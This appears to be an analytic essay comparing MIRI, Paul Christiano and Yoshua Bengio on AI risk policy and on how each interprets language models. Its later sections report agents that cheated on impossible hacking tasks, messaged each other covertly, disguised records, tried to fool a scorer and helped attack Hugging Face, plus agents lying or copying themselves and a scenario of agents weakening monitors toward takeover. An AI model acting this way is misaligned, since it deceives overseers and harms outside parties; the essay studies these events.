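| Prohibit superintelligence | Likely enough to outweigh losing its benefits for years or decades | Unlikely to arrive in the time a slowdown would buy | Likely enough to be worth trying for, though every country able to build it must join or be stopped |
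| Slow or pace development | Likely enough to outweigh a delay of months or a few years | Noticeably more likely with the extra time than without it | Fairly likely among the leading companies and, before long, between the US and China |
| Require audits and safety conditions | A small chance is enough | Likely enough that some developers could meet the conditions | Can be low at first, because one country can start alone |

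The choice between pacing and prohibition says surprisingly little about how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Suppose governments and companies adopt pacing with probability a, and the extra time then produces a solution that would otherwise have come too late with probability s. Pacing cuts the risk by a × s × r. Suppose they adopt a prohibition with probability b, and it holds until a solution exists with probability h. A prohibition then cuts the risk by b × h × r. Pacing does more to reduce the risk when

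a × s > b × h.

The risk r appears on both sides, so it cancels. With invented figures of 60% for a, 10% for b and 50% for h, pacing is better whenever s is above 1/12, or about 8%. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 95% should then make the same choice if they agree on the other four numbers. The risk matters again once the comparison includes the benefits of AI, because a prohibition delays them for longer and only a large enough risk can justify that.

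A demand for audits is vague unless it specifies what a developer has to show. Suppose a regulator allows a system only if its developer can prove that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million. If no developer can prove this, the rule is effectively a ban. If the regulator instead accepts good behaviour in tests, most companies would probably pass and carry on as before.

### Bengio's demands

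In September 2025 Bengio asked the UN Security Council for much more research on safe AI, under substantial government oversight and control, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. He made more specific requests a year later in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine and aviation and to require liability insurance, and he wanted developers to report all security incidents. In Berlin that November he complained that AI companies still do much of their own safety assessment, whereas drug companies have to convince independent evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment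 with AI*.

Bengio went further in an interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He said it was urgent to stop the advance towards systems that nobody is sure how to control, and that the most acute problem is the computing power companies use to train their next models. Most of companies' computing power now goes into this training, he said, when society could be getting more out of the systems it already has. MIRI's draft agreement sets numerical thresholds for computing power, while Bengio treated the right way to slow down as a question people still need to discuss.

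His open letter of October 2026 asks individual researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He argues that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. He told CBS that even the companies' safety staff are, in some ways, contributing to the danger.

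Unlike Bengio's other demands, this request assumes that a careful researcher does more good outside an AI company than inside one. If only the careful people leave, less careful people will train the next model. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks pressure on the companies has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, and he counts loud objections from their own staff as part of that pressure. Christiano's probability estimates also support staying, at least for some people, since he thinks existing methods will probably last and many of the people improving them work at the companies. Bengio could reply that LawZero needs these people more than the companies do.

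### Does confidence fit with alarm?

Bengio told a meeting at UN headquarters that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through human defences, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). This prediction is conditional, though it sounds like MIRI's. If he thought there was a 90% chance that somebody would solve alignment in time, AIs would get through in the other 10% of cases. If one in five of those cases led to catastrophe, the overall risk would be 2%. In October 2025 he said that even a 1% chance of extinction or the destruction of democracies was unacceptable, according to Slashdot's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* interview. He could therefore be very confident that alignment will be solved and still demand a stop.

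Bengio also has reasons that don't depend on the odds. A method for building safe AI won't help if companies ignore it. In his speech to the Security Council, he named misuse and the concentration of power alongside loss of control, and alignment research doesn't solve the first two. He told CBS that even if alignment is solved, society isn't ready for machines greatly superior to people, since people might use them against one another. In an interview reported in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he compared the problem to nuclear weapons and said that society needs time to build institutions and treaties.

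His demands are harder to reconcile with his plans for LawZero. In the October letter he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would also rule out a superintelligent version of the Scientist AI, because LawZero says its safety argument is not an absolute guarantee. He presumably means nobody should accept the risks companies are taking now. But if some small risk is acceptable, someone has to say how small, and his case for licensing depends on the answer.

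Bengio also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to. This helps explain why he appeals to employees as well as to governments, because a researcher can resign without waiting for a treaty.

### Christiano's policy work

Christiano's best-known policy statement is an October 2023 post on responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and commits to pausing if it can't implement them. ARC's evaluation team, which became METR, had helped develop the idea. Christiano supported these policies as a step towards regulation, but thought voluntary commitments alone were not enough.

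In the same post he wrote that a lasting, well-enforced global pause, including limits on making some kinds of computer hardware, would cut the risk significantly further if the world were united behind it. He didn't expect such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure that pausing large training runs in the West alone would reduce the risk. He thought developers could catch up quickly afterwards because chip makers would keep producing hardware, and that some of the work would move to countries with weaker rules.

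Christiano backed company policies in 2023, although he thought a global pause would be safer, because he thought governments wouldn't agree to one. His demand reflected his view of politics at least as much as his view of AI, so someone who knew only the demand might wrongly conclude that he thought a pause unnecessary.

In April 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of advanced models. His research starts from the claim that tests of behaviour can't rule out a system that games its training, but the institute's tests were largely meant to find out what models can do. A model that writes working attack code during a test has the ability to do so, while one that behaves well may still behave badly later. Christiano can therefore support testing for dangerous abilities without thinking that tests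 will show a system is aligned.

When he returned to ARC in 2026, he wrote that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, and that such a delay was less likely than not. He added that he wasn't commenting on the value of preparing for longer delays.

MIRI would mostly agree with this forecast, since it also thinks an international halt is unlikely. It disagrees with Christiano about the alternative because it is far more pessimistic than he is about alignment research. If Christiano shared that pessimism, he might see a small chance of a long halt as the best option left.

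### What signatures show

Someone who doesn't sign a joint statement on AI risk may be far more worried than the signers or far less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio was one of more than 1,000 experts who signed (Fortune, 2023). Yudkowsky didn't sign because, he explained in *TIME*, the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little to solve it. He thought six months would be better than nothing and said he respected the people who had signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, also declined, because he disagreed with the letter's premise.

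The Center for AI Safety published the next well-known statement in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 99% can both agree with the statement, and signers didn't have to agree on why AI might be dangerous or what anyone should do about it. The three executives went on building more powerful models, while Bengio later founded an organisation to build a different kind of AI.

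Much the same happened in September 2026. Bengio writes that Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the Security Council very similar to his own. About two weeks later, he asked their employees to resign.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, another project of the Future of Life Institute, is more demanding. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio signed it, and Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice did too. Bannon and Rice seem unlikely to share Bengio's worry about goals that nobody specified.

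Similarly, MIRI's main condition for ending a halt is a much better understanding of the science. But how long people expect a ban to last depends on what they expect from research. Bengio hopes for a safe design within years, while Soares's idea of enhancing human intelligence first could take decades. Both can still support a ban that ends when scientists agree.

In October 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. LeCun again refused to join. He argued that recent security incidents came from engineering failures rather than existential risks, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. But most safety standards, such as those in aviation, are meant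 to prevent engineering failures, so someone could share LeCun's view of the incidents and still want the new body.

Bengio's signatures also show that one person can support several policies without changing his mind about the danger. Between October 2025 and October 2026 he backed a prohibition, a licensing system and containment standards, while his explanation of what could go wrong stayed much the same. A historian with only the list of demands might think he had become more moderate, when he was probably supporting whatever seemed useful at the time.

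### Pacing or prohibition

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier AI development. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, replied that slowing down alone would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wanted governments to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. British MP Alex Sobel had already introduced a bill to do this.

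Miotti had set out his premises that June in the online magazine Persuasion. He saw no technical solution in sight, and pointed out that even if a scientist found one, another company or country could go ahead without it. He thought a ban would be enforceable because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Satellites can also spot data centres that use as much power as a small city. But within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient chips might make such projects too small to monitor.

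The best argument against pacing is that if researchers keep improving algorithms while companies train new models more slowly, a two-year slowdown could use up the time in which a ban was still enforceable. Unlike a prohibition, pacing also sets no point at which companies must stop, so they could still build superintelligence, only later.

Miotti goes too far when he says slowing down would do nothing. If an extra year of research has any chance of producing a solution, it reduces the risk. His evidence that no solution is in sight includes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. That estimate covers only what researchers know today, so it doesn't show how much they could learn in a year or two.

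The case for pacing is that governments can start before people agree on exactly what counts as superintelligence, and can tighten the slowdown as evidence of danger builds up. Countries also give up less, so they should be more willing to join. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei suggested independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting governments block training or releases. Over four generations of models, 90-day pauses would add up to about a year. That would be valuable if researchers were close to solving alignment, but it is much shorter than the four-year delay Christiano considers unlikely, and people who think alignment will take decades would expect it to help little.

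Slowing AI development takes coordination because a company that holds back alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies therefore have a reason to want rules that bind everyone. They may also want rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't, which is what the White House adviser David Sacks accuses Amodei of. Either motive could lead a company to ask for regulation, so the request alone doesn't show how dangerous its leaders think AI is.

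The details of a proposal are more informative. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt training only by proving to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. Wiblin is a critic working from a leaked draft, but if his account is right, the power to halt training would be very hard to use. Someone who expected it to be needed soon would be unlikely to design it that way.

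Neither plan has made much political progress. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Trump told the UN he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while China's ambassador called for closer cooperation. By the end of November, the US had no new law requiring companies to pace development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a strong bill to remain difficult to pass even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He sees better prospects for smaller measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents.

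This weakens the argument that pacing is the realistic option. If governments were six times as likely to adopt pacing as a prohibition, a modest chance of a quick technical solution would favour pacing, as in the earlier example. If they are only twice as likely, with a = 20%, b = 10% and h = 50%, pacing does more good than a prohibition only when s is above 25%. Bengio might accept a figure that high, but MIRI certainly wouldn't.

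In practice the two demands can be similar. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Until a company can prove its safeguards, such a limit is a prohibition. The limit's effect therefore depends on what counts as proof. MIRI would want people to understand how the system works, and Bengio would want independent experts to accept the developer's case. If regulators accepted good behaviour in tests as proof, a system that had learned to game its training could still pass.

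## How each group read language models and the 2026 agent incidents

Since language models began behaving better than many people had expected, people have disagreed about how much good behaviour proves. In 2026 some AI agents behaved much worse. Each group's response is better evidence of its hard core than its choice of work. A researcher may choose a project for many reasons besides her beliefs, but those reasons don't settle how she responds to an event her theory didn't lead her to expect. She has to give up some claim, and the claims she protects belong to her core.

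People misremember their past predictions, so what they wrote before the event matters more than what they say afterwards. The evidence also has to fit their theory poorly, because people can welcome supporting evidence without showing which parts of the theory they would defend.

They should also treat good and bad behaviour consistently, by counting both as evidence. Suppose a misaligned model visibly misbehaves in 10% of testing programmes and an aligned one in 1%, and an observer thinks the two kinds equally likely. If the model misbehaves, her probability that it is misaligned should rise from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. If it behaves well, the probability should fall to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. She can reasonably treat an incident as strong evidence and good conduct as weak evidence, because a misaligned model would usually behave well in tests too, but she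 can't disregard good conduct entirely.

### Did MIRI expect language models to follow instructions?

Some of MIRI's best-known illustrations of misalignment involved machines that took their instructions too literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this pretty realistic, as fictional depictions of AI go. Yudkowsky wrote about a man who wishes for his mother to be outside a building, and a genie who grants the wish by throwing her out of it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seldom makes such mistakes and generally does what people mean.

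In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's leaders should see GPT-4 as evidence that alignment is easier than they had thought. He separated two tasks. The first is to specify human values by producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. The second is to get an AI to care about that function. He claimed that MIRI had described both as hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to completing the first because it usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome would be bad. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

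Much of the reply dealt with the claim he hadn't made. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had not expected a superintelligence to find people hard to model. He said he had told stories like the one about the genie because complicated wishes are hard to get into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can predict exactly what people want. MIRI's 2014 research plan supports him on this. In it, Soares and Fallenstein had already written that an AI could work out what its programmers meant and still not act on it.

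Some of the record also supports Barnett. In 2016 Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". A defender of MIRI took this to mean finding the right part of an AI's model of a person and connecting it to the AI's own goals, which is much harder than getting sensible answers from a chatbot. But a later reviewer of Barnett's post remembered that around 2007 people in these circles had a broader worry, that a superintelligence could extract human values but would kill everyone before the information was any use. If they believed that, a harmless program that can describe human values is unexpected good news.

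The two sides also disagreed about how much language models' knowledge of human values helps with alignment. One participant pointed out that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger would be slower than the AI and know less about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the system and follow all of the system's reasoning. Their reply explains how an AI could get good advice about human values, but it doesn't explain why the AI would follow that advice.

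A defender of MIRI explained why it might be harder to train an AI to have the right goals than to have true beliefs. False beliefs will lead an AI to make mistakes in many subjects, which training will correct, but an AI with the wrong goal needn't make any mistakes. Suppose its developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it realises that acting as if it loved diamonds will let it calculate more digits, it will earn the same score as an AI that does love them. ARC's researchers had raised the same problem in 2021 with their example of two reporters that give identical answers in training.

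A critic answered that developers control the training signal, so they can punish bad conduct as thoroughly as false statements. That doesn't help with the pi enthusiast, whose conduct in training is perfect. The critic also argued that AI systems acquire the tendencies that training reinforces, and that developers can avoid reinforcing dangerous ones. This objection is more serious, because MIRI's argument works only if wrong goals are likely as well as hard to detect. The participants did not settle the objection, which depends on which goals training tends to produce, and they argued mostly from thought experiments.

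Yudkowsky did say how recent AI had changed his mind. He took the success of deep learning as a huge piece of evidence that alignment would not be solved, because nobody can see how the networks work. He took language models as a small piece of evidence that it would be, because readable sentences might become central to an AI's thinking. So he cared far more about how developers had built GPT-4 than about how well it behaved.

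MIRI revised its forecast of the order in which AI would gain abilities. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that the two of them had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that they should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its trainers intend. MIRI kept the claim that making an AI care is the hard part. This fits Lakatos's account of researchers protecting a core claim by revising secondary ones, but MIRI had stated the claim years earlier, and GPT-4's good behaviour was only weak evidence against it.

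Barnett thinks they were stronger evidence than that. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 could be faking its ethics, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do. He adds that this doesn't show that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align. A year after the exchange, he restated his main point more clearly, saying that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected a system to follow the goal its designers gave it to a disastrous extreme, and that today's language models mostly don't behave like that. He is right, and anyone who still uses the cauldron to explain the danger should acknowledge this.

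He also asked his opponents to name a kind of moral judgement that people can make but models still won't be able to make by 2028. One of them replied that the models' ability was not in dispute. The answer is consistent, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. Vojta Kovarik, who strongly endorses MIRI's account of the problem, offered a more helpful test. He would become more optimistic if developers could build language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without filtering their inputs and outputs.

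### Christiano's forecast and Bengio's surprise

Christiano had less to explain. In 2016, before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented, he wrote a post called *Prosaic AI alignment*. By "prosaic" he meant AI that people build by scaling up known methods, without discovering anything new about the nature of intelligence. He thought a large neural network could plausibly reproduce the fast part of human thinking, and that it might reach human level with trial-and-error training and simple additions such as memory and attention. When he reread the post in 2026, he judged it a good description of that year's AI. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the last ten years.

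This was an impressive guess, although "plausible" is a weak claim and Christiano was assessing his own work. He concluded that he had concentrated on inventing new methods and underrated scientific understanding. He therefore revised his view of what most alignment researchers should do, but kept his assumption about the kind of system they would be working on. Since events had favoured that assumption, we can't tell from this how hard he would defend it. The assumption would be seriously tested if a design quite unlike a neural network overtook the current ones.

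Language models changed Bengio's mind about the danger itself. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) recalled that ChatGPT would have sounded like science fiction a few years before. But ChatGPT's abilities were evidence about how fast AI was advancing. They gave him no particular reason to think that training instils goals nobody asked for, the assumption that is now the best candidate for LawZero's hard core.

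Bengio also said, when he launched LawZero in June 2025, that he had created it in response to signs of deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation in the most advanced models, according to Fortune (2025). MIRI's leaders formed their view of the danger before such models existed, and have since had to fit language models into it. Bengio has already given up one comfortable belief because of evidence, so he may be more willing than they are to change his mind again. But his present belief is recent, and he hasn't yet had to defend it against much conflicting evidence.

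### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to retrieve hidden text from a program by exploiting a specific flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

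These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, the testing organisation that grew out of ARC, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face seemed to be understanding how OpenAI would score them.

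An estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym contain no way to reach the hidden text through the permitted flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct text. But they had come to believe that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they set out to fool it, hoping that data at Hugging Face would help. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

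According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help them all cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. At least one refused because it considered the attack malicious. Some agents agreed to experiments that might ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the result. About 7% of the records contained actions that an agent had disguised, though as far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small trials.

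OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted anything important that it removed. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Most of the disagreement about the incident is over those two questions.

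### Three explanations

Christiano writes that a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward would only have to be smarter to try to take over the US government, and that nothing "conceptually surprising" would have to change. He describes current systems as obsessed with their short-term goals, and thinks they would take over only if it helped with the task at hand. But he thinks a powerful enough system that games its training might seize control to cheat without a penalty.

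Bengio is more concerned with where such goals come from. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he traces them to both stages of training, as LawZero does in its account of implicit agency. A system trained this way behaves as if it were seeking whatever earned reward, and a larger one trained for longer finds better ways to get it. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), he also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure may stop being reliable once people make it a target. He presents all this as hypotheses. If they are right, the misbehaviour could get worse as AI improves, unless companies change the principles of training.

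In August, Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that AI systems learn tendencies and don't simply follow instructions. He said developers train the systems on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the systems pick up whatever helps, including cheating and accumulating resources. He compared companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans, which are useful but won't make the potion of immortality work. He said today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that there would be no second chance once they could succeed.

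All three had said similar things before July 2026:

| | Earlier version of the explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An AI guarding a diamond may tamper with the camera instead (2021) | More capable models cheat less after ordinary changes to training, even where they could get away with it |
| Bengio | Agents show goals that nobody programmed (2025) | Unintended goals fade as agents improve, or appear just as often in predictors trained without such rewards |
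| Soares | Intelligent agents have reasons by default to deceive and manipulate people (2015) | Systems that could gain lasting control of something valuable keep passing up the chance |

Bengio's earlier statement is the closest match to the Hugging Face incident. In Time's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, he described models that hacked the computer when they detected that they were going to lose at chess. Those models cheated to satisfy a measure of success, as the agents at Hugging Face did, but each acted alone.

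Nobody predicted the details of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra's personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong before the investigation began: the number of agents, the amount of secret messaging, the agents' motive, their willingness to help other agents, and their effort to alter records. She had expected to find the agents stealing answers. Cotra and two others wrote ARC's report about the diamond, so knowing the theory well was not enough to predict what the agents would do.

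The agents' help for one another is hard to explain by reward alone. Bengio writes that collaboration follows rationally from seeking reward when agents have overlapping goals. This explains why an agent would share information in the hope of getting some back, but not why it would give up its own chance of success. Bengio can instead explain the sacrifice as imitation, since people often write about loyalty. But if he attributes selfish behaviour to reward and generous behaviour to imitation, he could explain almost anything the agents did, so he would need to say in advance which influence would be stronger.

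The sacrifices may also have been smaller than they look. Agents recruiting for the experiments looked for others with little budget left, and told some recruits that they had already spoiled their own scores. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training caused the helpfulness, neither imitation of human loyalty nor a general drive for reward is needed to explain it.

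LawZero could one day test Bengio's explanation with an experiment. If he is right, the predictors he and his colleagues want to build should develop far fewer goals of their own than equally capable systems trained in the usual way.

Christiano's claim is harder to test because he says that larger models could try to take over, not that they will. A decade of well-behaved models would make his scenario look less likely without showing that it was impossible. His description of current systems as fixated on the immediate task is easier to check, and the attack fits it. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found no connection to its own task, whereas an agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had reasons to stay.

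Soares's claim that AI is safe only because it would fail is compatible with almost any behaviour before the point of no return. Models that behave well may be too weak to gain from behaving badly, while those that behave badly have shown their tendencies early. Researchers can still test the claim on a small scale by giving models chances to gain something they could keep. His comparison with alchemy assumes that safety teams can't succeed, since nobody can make a potion of immortality, but that is what their members dispute. He was more cautious about his book's title, which he told Exame to read as a warning about a bus heading for a cliff, where a tree might catch the bus but the sensible thing is to stop first.

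Soares treats the incidents as a sign of the danger, whereas MIRI's leaders had given GPT-4's good conduct very little weight. These positions can be consistent, since bad conduct can be much stronger evidence than good conduct, as in the example with 91% and 48%. But they have to give good conduct some weight, and each further year of it should add a little more.

The attack reveals less about the groups' core assumptions than language models did. All three explanations led people to expect something like it, so it can't show which is right, and none of the three men had to give up any of his views. It was a problem mainly for people who had expected AI agents to stay within their instructions.

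### Was it just poor containment?

Such people can reply that the incident was an engineering failure. OpenAI gave a large number of agents impossible tasks, left them running for days and failed to isolate them from each other or the internet. One commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply used machines with no connection to anything else. Another doubted that the agents were "rogue" and thought they might just have been trying very hard to complete the task. LeCun takes much the same view of recent security incidents. On this view, companies need better isolation and tests, and the attack doesn't bring a takeover closer.

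Much of this is right. The impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and weak isolation let them find each other. If OpenAI had kept the agents off the internet, they could not have harmed Hugging Face. But containment limits agents' actions, and the disagreement is about what they will try to do.

In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits as US* reported that Reuters had found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models lied, copied themselves or tested their limits. In a simulated competition for contracts, agents made at least one false claim in 84–88% of sessions, and lied more often after learning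 from earlier rounds. American models did no better. Most of these incidents happened in contained tests, and Reuters found no sign of a Chinese-powered agent breaking loose online. Good containment can therefore prevent the damage, but it doesn't stop agents from misbehaving.

Bengio would largely agree with the other half of the deflationary reading, that the fault lay in what OpenAI rewarded. But he doubts that anyone can specify the right thing to reward completely enough for a system that is very good at finding loopholes. Anyone who holds the deflationary view has to think that developers can close loopholes faster than better models find new ones. That is a reasonable hope for hacking tasks, where a program can check the answer, but less reasonable for tasks that people can't easily judge.

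Cotra, at the opposite extreme, writes that compared with the cheating that was public six months earlier, the attack feels like more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents keeping a secret foothold inside an AI company, recruiting newer models and weakening the systems that monitor them, while the company hands them more of its work. She thinks agents will probably be able to establish such a foothold within six months.

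Cotra's percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows the full distance it is measured against. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer and took little care to hide from people. Most of them stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Cotra accepts that they weren't pursuing a long-term plan, but argues that they could easily have hidden from people if they had focused on that. The disguised records are some evidence for this.

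Better information about training would help decide between these views. METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether a developer's remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The deflationary reading would look much stronger if OpenAI traced the cheating to a few badly designed tasks and agents trained without them stopped cheating. Cheating that came back under many different training schemes would strongly support Bengio's reading. Researchers would also have to check agents when they had no reason to suspect a test, because retraining might only have taught them to cheat when they thought nobody would notice.
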